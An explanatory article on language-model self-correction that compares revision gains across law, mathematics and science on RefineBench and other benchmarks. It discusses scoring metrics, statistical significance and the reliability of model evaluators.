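# Why language models improve their own answers more in some domains than in others: law, science and mathematics

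## What self-correction is and how improvement is measured

Researchers use the term "self-correction" for any process in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar services, changes its own earlier answer in order to improve it. In the simplest form, the user sends one more message asking the model to review its answer and do better. This improves results considerably on some tasks, makes little difference on others, and worsens results on a few.

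*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second pass helped Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on some tasks but not others. On logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a long list of conditions, its share of correct solutions rose from 75.64% to 93.59%. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, its score went from 35.0% to 34.5%, and in Codenames, a game of one-word clues, its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The instructions differed slightly between tasks, as the model wrote a critique before revising its multiple-choice answers but not its puzzle solutions. When the results of all five models were pooled, revision improved scores on every test, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

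How much models improve their own answers varies between fields of knowledge, as well as between puzzles and games. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *RefineBench* that two leading models improved noticeably in law and little in mathematics, while a third did the reverse.

### Three kinds of revision

Self-correction in the broad sense includes revision with outside help. For example, a model might write a spreadsheet formula, run it, get an error message and rewrite the formula. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count this as self-correction, along with revision that relies on web searches or special training. Their only firm condition is that the model refines its answer at the time of use. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) classify self-correction as "inference refinement",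 meaning that the output changes but the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not. Without some added memory, the model can therefore repeat a mistake it has already corrected.

Self-refinement is narrower, because the person asking the model to revise tells it nothing about what is wrong. For example, a job applicant might read a model's draft of a cover letter and type "make this better". Much of the literature calls nearly the same thing "intrinsic self-correction".

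In guided refinement, the model is told which requirements its last answer failed to meet. The applicant now types "you left out my nursing certificate and the date I can start", so the model has to fix these omissions but doesn't have to identify them first.

Some early studies of self-correction used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Kamoi and colleagues call such designs unrealistic because a real user has no answer key. They also distinguish fair from unfair comparisons. If a model can search the web while revising but not while writing its first answer, the improvement may come more from the search than from the revision.

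### The steps of a revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writer who drafts "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude, and rewrites it as a polite request. The writer has found a fault and fixed it, and must then decide whether the message is ready or needs another look. A writer can fail at any one of these steps and still do the others well.

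The Self-Refine method turns them into a loop around a single model:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives that answer with a prompt for feedback. The prompt includes worked examples of comments that point to a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change.
3. The model receives its answer and the feedback together and writes a new version. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake.
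4. The loop ends after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback signals that nothing more needs doing.

In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model identified the loop as slow and proposed the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in the next version.

Other designs leave out the written feedback and just ask for a better answer, which Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. Any checking for errors then happens unseen as the model rewrites. RefineBench allows up to five turns, or rounds of answering, and the model decides at each turn whether to keep revising.

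*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) divides the first step further, into detecting that an error exists and locating it, and cites earlier research that places the main bottleneck there. Madaan and colleagues had examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics and traced nearly all of them to the feedback, but many of these failures came from choosing the wrong fix rather than overlooking the error. The feedback pointed to the wrong place in 33% of the failures and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out good advice badly.

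Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The working often contains checks and changes of approach, marked by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", so some revision has already happened before the first answer appears. Stav and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why the strongest model they tested, Gemini Pro, gained less than weaker ones. The other possible reason is that it solved 97% of the logic puzzles at the first attempt and had little room to improve.

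### How researchers score an answer

How to measure improvement depends on the task. A single-answer task has one correct result, such as the price of five bagels or option C, so a program can check answers against a key. An open-ended task, such as writing an essay on a disputed contract, has many possible answers that fulfil it to different degrees.

For single-answer tasks the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of answers that match the key. To calculate it, a program first has to extract the final answer from the model's text. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that the program's success can change between the first answer and the revision for reasons unrelated to reasoning. For example, a model may reach its length limit before stating a result, then state it clearly in the revision, which raises the score even though its reasoning has not changed.

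Improvement in open-ended work can be measured by preference, where a human or machine judge compares two texts and picks the better one. The result is only relative, so a revision can win most of its comparisons even when both texts are poor.

The other common option is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria written for each question. RefineBench has about ten criteria per question. An evaluator model (a second language model) checks whether the answer meets each one. Lee and colleagues report two scores. Acc is the average percentage of checklist items that an answer satisfies, and Pass is the percentage of questions whose answer satisfies every item.

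A revision can raise Pass while lowering Acc, so whether it counts as an improvement can depend on the measure. Suppose a model writes two essays, each with a ten-item checklist. The first essay meets nine items and the second meets six, so Acc is 75 and Pass is 0. After revision, the first meets all ten and the second meets only three, so Acc falls to 65 and Pass rises to 50.

The gain is the score at the last turn minus the score at turn 1, in percentage points, whichever score is used. For example, a model might first get 60 of 100 questions right. Revision then makes 8 of the 40 wrong answers right and 5 of the 60 right answers wrong, so the model ends with 63, a gain of 3 points. The repair rate, the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The damage rate, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, is 5 out of 60, or about 8%. If revision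 had made 11 right answers wrong instead of 5, the gain would have been minus 3 points.

Gains from revision are often negative. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three single-answer tasks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. But one model gained more than 25 points on mathematics, and another gained more than 27 on cause and effect. Averaging these results would hide most of the differences that need explaining.

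### Self-Refine and the early history

Improvement varied by task from the start. Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine in March 2023 and reported an average improvement of about 20 points across seven tasks. The paper did much to popularise the idea that a model could improve its own work without further training. The results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, were much less uniform than the average suggests.

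| Task | What the score measures | First answer | After revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 | +49.2 |
| Reversing the tone of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 | +32.4 |
| Sentences that must include 20 to 30 given words | Coverage of the words | 15.0 | 45.0 | +30.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, as judged by GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 | +28.8 |
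| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 | +25.6 |
| Making code faster | Programs sped up | 27.3 | 36.0 | +8.7 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | +0.2 |

Three of the five largest gains were measured by preference, and a fourth by GPT-4's judgement of variable names. The two dialogue figures add up to 100 because they are shares of wins in the same comparisons, and the revised reply won about three in four. The 25.4 is therefore the share of comparisons the first reply won, not the share of first replies that were good, and the difference of 49.2 points is not on the same scale as a gain in problems solved. In a separate blind comparison of 150 dialogue examples, the paper's own authors also preferred the revision, choosing it 47.58% of the time and the first reply 19.66%, but they had no preference in about a third of cases.

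This objection doesn't apply to the sentence-writing task, since a program can check which words appear, but the task's first prompt didn't fully state the requirement. When Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote the prompt to do so in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Mathematics scores hardly changed. GPT-4 could have gained only about seven points, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the older GPT-3.5 started and finished at 64.1. Madaan and colleagues attribute the result to the fault-finding step. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Once an outside source told GPT-3.5 which answers were wrong, its score rose to 68.9. GPT-3.5 had at first missed more than a third of the problems, so knowing that an answer was wrong was evidently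 not enough for it to correct most of them.

Later in 2023, however, Huang and colleagues reported that models became less accurate on reasoning questions when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers break into parts that a model can check separately.

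Results are still mixed with newer models. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on several of them. GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.67% to 16.67% on AIME 2025, but this mathematics competition has thirty questions, so the gain was only three more correct answers. The same model fell from 30.67% to 10.67% on mate-in-one chess problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, dropped from 84.69% to 52.04% on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

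### Revision in everyday use

People often ask for revisions. Lee and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and estimated that roughly 16,000 of 159,134 queries (10.24%) requested some form of refinement. This figure includes requests whether or not they name a fault. It is approximate because the analysis covered only English queries and used a small language model to classify them.

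Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* reports a much higher figure. According to The Decoder, 85.7% of the 9,830 Claude conversations it studied showed signs of iteration and refinement. This does not conflict with the lower figure, because Anthropic counted whole conversations and included any in which the user gradually shaped the result, presumably in many cases by saying what to change.

Developers also build revision into products, where the user may never see the first draft. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a guide for programmers, describes a loop in which one call to a model writes a response and another evaluates it. It recommends the loop where the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the response. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gives similar advice in *Workflow for evaluators and reflect-refine loops* for work where a single pass is unreliable, but it also lists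 output whose quality is subjective as suitable. A developer of a legal drafting tool could read Anthropic's guide as advising caution and AWS's as encouraging the loop. Each extra pass takes time and computing, and if nobody compares the two drafts, a revision that makes the answer worse still reaches the user.

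## The benchmark that found larger gains in law than in mathematics

RefineBench contains 1,000 questions from 11 fields, including law, mathematics, physics and the humanities. Lee and colleagues built it because earlier studies had tested self-correction mainly on mathematics and code, and they thought essays and legal problems might lead to different conclusions. The benchmark uses the same revision instruction, maximum number of turns and evaluator model for every field, so its results for law and mathematics are easier to compare than results from separate studies.

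### Where the questions come from

Most of the law questions are essay questions from the California Bar Exam, the state's licensing test for lawyers. They cover contracts, property, criminal law, evidence and about a dozen other subjects. The most common subject is professional responsibility, which concerns lawyers' ethical duties. Many of the humanities and social science questions come from entrance essay tests at three South Korean universities, Sungkyunkwan, Sogang and Kyung Hee. Applicants read several short passages and use some of them to explain or criticise the others. The researchers translated these questions with language models and checked the translations by hand. They also converted the graphs and tables in some questions into text.

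The other two sources are Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects, and a set of mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford University.

| Field | Questions | Average checklist items per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 321 | 9.1 |
| Humanities and social science | 185 | 8.8 |
| Statistics | 163 | 10.5 |
| Law | 142 | 13.4 |
| Physics | 69 | 9.9 |
| Computer science and AI | 51 | 8.7 |
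| Chemistry | 18 | 9.7 |
| Other (chess, trivia, musicology and so on) | 17 | 8.0 |
| Engineering | 14 | 10.5 |
| Biology and medicine | 11 | 7.9 |
| Economics and business | 9 | 7.6 |

Mathematics and statistics together have 484 questions, nearly half the total, so a model's overall score depends heavily on them. Several of the sciences have very few. Biology and medicine share 11 questions, so each one is worth about 9 points of that field's Pass score, while each law question is worth 0.7 points.

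The State Bar of California publishes its exam questions online, so models may have seen them during training. Lee and colleagues checked for this with a method that estimates whether a model has memorised a text, and found signs of memorisation in 0.1% of the questions and 0.5% of the reference answers. But they ran the check on LLaMA2-13B, an older model that is not one of the 34 they tested, so it doesn't rule out that the newer models had seen more.

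### Making the checklists

Some questions came with marking criteria written by the institution that set them. Most came only with a reference answer, a good answer to compare others against. For these, the researchers gave the question and the reference answer to three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and asked them to write a checklist.

The researchers prompted the models to work out what made the reference answer good and to turn each point into a yes-or-no checklist item. They asked for specific items, such as whether a response mentions a particular piece of knowledge or reaches a particular intermediate conclusion, rather than whether it is clear or fluent. They then edited the checklists by hand. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 mark the reference answers against the checklists and removed the 1.1% of items that a reference answer failed. Experts with doctorates later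 judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items to be appropriate, although the sample included no law items.

Law questions have two reference answers on average, while those in mathematics and statistics have one. When a question had several, the models were prompted to look for what the answers had in common. A law checklist should therefore consist mostly of points that more than one strong candidate made.

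Even when a question has a single correct answer, its checklist also covers the working. In one mathematics question, a marble jumps at random between numbered bins until it lands in one that lets it escape or one that melts it, and the model has to find the probability that it escapes, which is 3/10. The seven-item checklist includes whether the response sets up an equation from the marble's possible jumps and whether it solves the resulting equations correctly. A response could set everything up properly, make an arithmetic error and still meet most of the items, but a response of only "3/10" would fail most of them. Gains in mathematics on RefineBench therefore differ from gains in correct final answers, which Madaan and colleagues counted in their school mathematics test.

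Some questions in the mathematical fields also require more than a short answer. One statistics question lists six statements about sequences of random variables and asks for a proof or a counterexample for each.

### Five turns and a stop signal

At turn 1, the model answers the question. At each later turn, it receives the same short message, whatever the field. The message tells the model to reply "TERMINATE" if there is "absolutely nothing left to refine", and otherwise to "continue refining your previous response". It doesn't mention the checklist or suggest where the answer might have faults. It also doesn't ask the model to write a critique first, so this is what Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. The process ends when the model replies "TERMINATE" or after turn 5.

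GPT-4.1 is the evaluator. At each turn, it receives the question, the current answer and the whole checklist, and outputs "Yes" or "No" for each item without an explanation. The evaluation prompt doesn't include the reference answer. In the marble question, for instance, no checklist item states the right probability, so GPT-4.1 has to assess whether the model found it without having it to compare against.

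The tested models could write at most 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in the wording, so a model might answer the same question differently if asked again.

The two scores follow directly from the evaluator's decisions. Suppose a question has *N* checklist items and the answer at turn *t* satisfies *N*<sub>c</sub> of them. Then:

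- Acc<sub>t</sub> = 100 × *N*<sub>c</sub> / *N*
- Pass<sub>t</sub> = 1 if *N*<sub>c</sub> = *N*, and 0 otherwise

The researchers then average each score over all the questions and multiply the average for Pass by 100.

A Pass is harder to get on a longer checklist. If a model had a 95% chance of satisfying each item, and the items were independent, it would pass about 63% of questions with nine items but only 51% of questions with thirteen. Real items are not independent, since an essay that overlooks a legal doctrine may miss several at once. Still, a law essay generally has more ways to fall short of a Pass than a mathematics solution does.

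### A law question from first answer to final score

In one of the bar exam questions, Steve owns two neighbouring pieces of land near a lake. He signs a contract to sell the lakefront one to Belle for $400,000. The contract includes five 100-year-old oak trees and a right of way across Steve's other land to the nearby road, but it gives the road the wrong name. Steve then receives an offer of $550,000 from someone else and decides to break the contract. Belle also learns that he plans to cut down the oaks to improve his view. The question asks which remedies she could seek to obtain the land, and which if she can't have it.

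The checklist has 15 items. Some concern emergency court orders to stop Steve from selling the land or felling the trees. Others are about correcting the road name in the contract, and about specific performance, a court order that would force Steve to complete the sale. The remaining items include a reduction in price if the trees are already gone, and damages of $150,000, the difference between the two offers.

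Lee and colleagues print this question with its reference answer and checklist but without any model's attempt, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Suppose a model's first essay covers the court orders, the road name, specific performance and the main calculation of damages. It omits the defences Steve might raise against specific performance, the reduction in price, and the defences he might raise against paying damages. GPT-4.1 answers "Yes" to 12 of the 15 checklist items. Acc for this question is 80, and Pass is 0.

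The model receives the standard message and continues. Its second essay adds a paragraph on whether Belle delayed too long or acted unfairly herself, and another on the reduced price. It cuts a passage on other kinds of damages to make room. The essay gains two items and loses one, so it now meets 13, which raises Acc to 86.7 but leaves Pass at 0.

At turn 3, the model restores the missing passage and adds a discussion of whether Belle did enough to limit her losses. The essay now meets all 15 items, and both Acc and Pass reach 100. At turn 4, the model sends the stop signal.

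Measured by Pass, the answer improved only at turn 3, although the second essay had gained two items and lost one. If the model had stopped after turn 2, this question would have added nothing to its Pass gain in law. An essay that rose from two items to fourteen would also have added nothing.

### Results across all fields

Of the 34 models, 14 had a higher Pass score at turn 5 than at turn 1, and 20 had a lower one. The changes were small, ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. The table gives six of the results. It uses the gains that Lee and colleagues report, which sometimes differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the rounded scores.

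| Model | Pass, turn 1 | Pass, turn 5 | Gain in Pass | Acc, turn 1 | Acc, turn 5 | Gain in Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | +1.8 | 72.5 | 71.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | +1.7 | 53.4 | 58.6 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | +2.6 | 67.8 | 70.0 | +2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | +2.1 | 64.5 | 64.8 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | −1.6 | 67.9 | 64.2 | −3.7 |
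| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | −0.1 | 44.8 | 34.5 | −10.3 |

The models had plenty of room to improve. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, initially satisfied every checklist item on fewer than a third of the questions. The models could do much better with help. Claude Opus 4.1 reached a Pass score of 98.4 when its prompts listed the items it had failed.

Most of the limited improvement came early. Claude Opus 4.1 made its whole gain in Pass at turn 2 and then stayed at 20.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro made two thirds of its gain at turn 2, while GPT-5 rose until turn 4 and then fell slightly. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason at greater length raised its scores but did not much increase its gains in later turns.

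Reasoning models were generally better at revising. Pass rose for nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models but for only two of the 13 models without reasoning training, and Acc fell for all 13 of the latter. In the clearest comparison, between two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B released in July 2025, the ordinary version lost 1.6 points of Pass and the one that reasons at length gained 1.4. But reasoning did not guarantee an improvement. DeepSeek-R1's Pass score barely changed because it had few complete answers to lose, while its average answer got considerably worse.

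Pass and Acc also diverge for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed more checklists after revision but satisfied a slightly smaller share of items on average. At turn 1, GPT-5 completed far more checklists than Claude Opus 4.1 but satisfied a smaller share of items overall, so its answers must more often have been either complete or far from complete. The limit of 10,000 tokens may be one reason. If GPT-5 sometimes used up its tokens on reasoning before finishing its answer, a second turn would give it another chance, which might also explain why its Acc rose so much. Lee and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

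### Results by field

Lee and colleagues also compared the gains of leading reasoning models by field. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Both made limited gains in mathematics and statistics, which the researchers treated as one group. GPT-5 improved little in law but performed well in mathematics and statistics, though the researchers give no figures for GPT-5 in their discussion of these results.

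They describe the changes in science and engineering as marginal, from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.5. They label this group "STEM", which normally includes mathematics, but they discuss mathematics and statistics separately. The label therefore presumably covers physics, computer science, chemistry, engineering and biology, which have 163 questions in total.

The researchers do not state in their discussion which score these gains refer to, but it is probably Pass, the score they use for their main results. If so, Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law means that it ended with about 11 more complete essays out of 142 than it started with, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 5.0 points means about seven more. With so few essays, chance could account for part of the difference.

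The gains in law are nevertheless large compared with the overall gains. Law makes up 14% of the questions, so Claude Opus 4.1's improvement there would contribute about 1.1 points to its overall gain of 2.1. Its average gain on the other 858 questions was about 1.2 points, less than a sixth of its gain in law. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, law would contribute about 0.7 of the 1.8 points, and the average gain on the other questions was about 1.3 points.

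GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in different fields, but GPT-5's overall gain of 1.7 points is almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Judged by overall scores alone, they look about equally good at revising their work.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-refine varies considerably between fields, which fits their results. They also conclude that law shows "clear evidence of strong self-refinement capability". That claim is too broad, because it rests on two models and GPT-5 refined poorly on the same essays. A safer conclusion is that some models can noticeably improve their legal essays without being told what is wrong.

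The paper offers no tested explanation for the difference between fields. Its experiments on why self-refinement is difficult compare kinds of feedback, but it doesn't report the results separately for law and mathematics. It lists as a limitation that the patterns may vary with the field, the difficulty of the questions, the wording of the prompt and settings such as the length limit.

The cause is hard to identify from these results alone because the law and mathematics questions differ in more than subject. The law questions call for long essays, have longer checklists and usually come with two reference answers. Many of the mathematics questions have one correct result, and a model that starts with the wrong method may have to start over. The humanities questions also call for essays, so they could help separate the effect of the subject from that of the task's form, but the researchers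 do not discuss how much the models gained on them.

GPT-5 answered the same law questions as the other two models, and GPT-4.1 marked its answers against the same checklists. Whatever makes legal essays easier to improve did not help every model equally. Unless the reversal was due to chance, a full explanation must also account for differences between the models, such as how complete their first answers were or how readily they changed them.

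All 34 models, including the three in the comparison between law and mathematics, date from 2025 or earlier. The results may not hold for the newer models their developers have since released. Repeating the test is fairly easy because Lee and colleagues have published the questions, along with software that reports Acc and Pass for each field. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-refinement, the evaluator cost about four cents per question.

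## How much of the difference may come from chance and scoring

Claude Opus 4.1's gain of 7.8 points in law was measured on 142 essays, with one evaluator model and a score that counts only complete answers. Any of these could make law look different from mathematics even if the model revised equally well in both.

The gains by field in Lee and colleagues' chart must be in Pass rather than Acc. The chart shows 12 gains for three models, and only the law gains of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are higher than 4.6 points. GPT-5 therefore gained at most 4.6 points in each field, but its Acc rose by 5.2 points across the whole benchmark, which would be impossible if the chart showed Acc. Because the gains are in Pass, each one corresponds to a number of completed answers.

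### Counting the essays

Different combinations of gains and losses could have produced Claude's net gain of 11 complete essays in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro's net gain of seven. Claude might have completed 11 essays and spoiled none, or completed 20 and spoiled nine that were already complete.

McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for before-and-after results, gives these two cases very different weight. It counts only the essays whose result changed. If revision had no real tendency to help or harm, each of these essays would be as likely to become complete as to stop being complete, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses all land the same way about once in 1,000 attempts (2 × ½<sup>11</sup>). Twenty-nine tosses split 20 to nine, or more unevenly, about 6% of the time.

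| Essays completed | Essays spoiled | Net gain | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 4 | 11 | 1.9% |
| 18 | 7 | 11 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 6.1% |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 14.3% |

Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5%. Claude's gain would meet that standard if Claude spoiled no more than seven complete essays, and Gemini's would if Gemini spoiled no more than one. Lee and colleagues report improvements and losses separately only for DeepSeek's models, so we don't know how many essays Claude and Gemini spoiled.

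Making more comparisons also raises the chance that at least one gain will look significant by luck. If the 12 gains on the chart were independent and revision had no real effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one fell below the 5% mark. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.4%. Claude's law gain would meet this stricter standard only if Claude spoiled at most one essay, and Gemini's could not meet it. Two models gained in law, which is less likely to happen by luck than a gain in one, but they answered the same questions and had the same evaluator, so their results are not entirely separate evidence.

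A real gain in law would not by itself show that law differs from other fields, because Claude also gained about 1.2 points on the questions outside law. The difference to explain is therefore roughly 6.6 points. If Claude completed 20 essays and spoiled nine, the standard error of its law gain (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 3.7 points, and the difference would be less than twice that. If it spoiled none, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the difference would be almost three times that.

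Models also produce different answers each time they run. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured this in *ProfBench* by running each model 16 times on long professional reports. The standard deviation between runs was 3.4 points for GPT-5's chemistry score and 3.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro's finance score. *ProfBench* used only 40 tasks, so scores on 142 law essays should vary less. Gains on RefineBench are also measured between two versions from the same conversation, which removes some of the variation. Still, RefineBench's main results have no error intervals, so readers can't tell how much the 7.8 points might change if someone repeated the test.

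GPT-5's results are harder to attribute to chance. The lowest figure on the chart is a loss of 2.0 points, so GPT-5 lost at most a net three essays in law. Its gain in mathematics and statistics was at most 4.6 points, or 22 of 484 questions. A net gain of 22 would meet the 5% standard if no more than about 110 questions changed between complete and incomplete. Even a gain too large to attribute to chance could come from something other than better reasoning.

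### Complete answers and average answers

Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pass score rose by 1.8 points while its Acc fell by 1.1, which is possible because Pass counts only complete answers. Gemini finished with 18 more complete answers among the 1,000 questions. If each of them had been one item short on a ten-item checklist, completing them would have raised Acc by only about 0.2 points. Its other answers would then have lost about 1.3 points of Acc, or roughly 130 checklist items.

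The two scores moved in opposite directions for seven of the 34 models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.8 points on Pass and lost 3.9 on Acc. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 0.5 points on Pass and gained 6.1 on Acc. A developer who wants fewer essays with gaps and one who wants better essays on average could therefore disagree about whether to use revision.

Some of the drops in Acc may come from how models reply. The revision message tells a model to continue refining its response but doesn't tell it to write out the whole answer again. If a model sends only a new paragraph, the evaluator sees that paragraph alone and may mark everything else as missing, though a person reading the conversation would see both the original answer and the addition.

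Complete-answer scoring could have a large effect in law. The law checklists contain 1,900 items. If each of Claude's 11 newly completed essays had been just one item short, and nothing else changed, 11 extra items would have produced the whole 7.8-point gain in Pass, while Acc would have risen by only about 0.6 points. Claude may well have improved its essays much more than that, but we can't tell from the Pass gain.

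### Whether longer checklists exaggerate the gain

Law checklists have about 13 items, compared with nine in mathematics, so a Pass is harder to get in law. But a longer checklist can make an improvement look either larger or smaller.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of satisfying each item, and the items are independent. Its chance of satisfying all *n* items is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. A small increase in *p* raises this chance by about *n* × *p*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times the increase. The 13-item checklist therefore magnifies the improvement more than the nine-item one only if:

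13*p*<sup>12</sup> > 9*p*<sup>8</sup>

Dividing both sides by 13*p*<sup>8</sup> gives *p*<sup>4</sup> > 9/13, so *p* must be above about 0.91. The table shows how much Pass rises with the same one-point improvement at three starting levels.

| Share of items satisfied | Rise in Pass with 9 items | Rise in Pass with 13 items |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 81% | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| From 90% to 91% | 4.1 points | 3.9 points |
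| From 95% to 96% | 6.2 points | 7.5 points |

At turn 1, Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 64.5% of checklist items across all fields and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 72.5%. Unless their law essays were far better than their other answers, longer checklists should have made their gains in law look smaller.

The items are plainly not independent, however. If they were, a model that satisfied 72.5% of them would complete a ten-item checklist only about 4% of the time, but Gemini completed 29.5% of its checklists. Many of its answers must have satisfied all or nearly all of the items, while others fell well short. Among the strongest essays, the share of satisfied items might exceed 91%, in which case the longer checklist would exaggerate an improvement.

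Within this simple model, though, the exaggeration can never exceed 13/9, or about 1.4 times. Claude's gain in law was more than six times its average gain elsewhere, so checklist length alone is a poor explanation. The number of essays that were a single item short at turn 1 matters more, and an average over all fields can't show that.

### How reliable the evaluator is

The evaluator, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts on 90 of the 100 decisions they checked, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 83% and 94%. This is little evidence about agreement in law, because the decisions came from the same 100 samples as the experts' check of the checklist items, which included none from law. Lee and colleagues list all 854 items by field: 95 in chemistry, 161 in humanities and social science, 162 in mathematics and statistics, 344 in computer science and 92 in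 engineering. Computer science supplied 40% of the items, although it has only 5% of the benchmark's questions.

Small scoring errors matter more when an answer has to satisfy every item. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected one satisfied item in ten at random, a perfect law essay with 13 items would pass only about a quarter of the time, and a perfect mathematics solution with nine items would pass 39% of the time. The researchers ran the evaluator on a setting that removes most randomness, so an unchanged answer should usually get the same marks each time. Errors that repeat in this way lower the scores both before and after revision, so they have little effect on the measured gain. The gain could still be misleading if a revision changes the evaluator's decision without changing the substance of the answer.

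Evidence from a Polish legal exam gives reason for caution. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in an invented case. The official committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

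| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark out of 100 | GPT-4o's mark out of 100 | Committee's mark for legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o's marks were much too high and did not reflect most of the differences in quality. The committee's marks spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned only five. An evaluator that marks too high could still measure a gain correctly if it overrated the first answer and the revision equally. But one that can't tell a poor judgment from a very poor one would miss real improvements, and it might reward a confident new paragraph that cites the wrong law. The committee remarked that GPT-4.1's judgment looked legitimate until one read it carefully.

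The Polish result doesn't transfer directly to RefineBench. It covers only three judgments, and the grader was GPT-4o rather than GPT-4.1 and had to award up to 30 points for a broad quality. RefineBench items are narrower, so GPT-4.1 may be able to tell whether an essay mentions a court order to stop the sale of land, even if it can't reliably judge a whole legal argument.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on narrower decisions of this kind. They had experts judge whether a response met a criterion in more than 7,000 cases, and used half of these cases to test model graders. They scored the graders with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria the response met and criteria it missed. GPT-4.1 scored 80.9 in physics, 80.0 in consulting, 71.0 in finance and 69.2 in chemistry. These scores aren't comparable with the 90% on RefineBench, which measures simple agreement. But the gap of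 almost 12 points between physics and chemistry suggests that a grader may not be equally reliable in law and mathematics.

GPT-4.1 also accepted about 5 percentage points more criteria than the experts did. The gap was nearly the same for models from three developers (5.5 points for OpenAI's o3, 5.0 for Grok 4 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-R1), so bias towards OpenAI's models probably doesn't explain GPT-5's results on RefineBench. In law, such a bias would have worked against the pattern anyway.

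The checklists could introduce errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on marking with explicit criteria, reports that criteria written by models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and to neglect requirements that a task leaves unstated. In one comparison it cites, replacing such criteria with human ones improved graders' accuracy by 27% on average. The survey also cites evidence that rewording a criterion changes graders' decisions. RefineBench is less exposed to the first problem because its researchers based the criteria on reference answers and edited them by hand. However, it includes no check of whether rewording the law criteria would change the grader's decisions.

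Graders may also favour longer answers, and revised essays are often longer. But length had a limited effect when Wang and colleagues changed GPT-5's verbosity setting, which controls how much it writes. They used a different grader from RefineBench's.

| Verbosity setting | Average length in characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2 |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2 |
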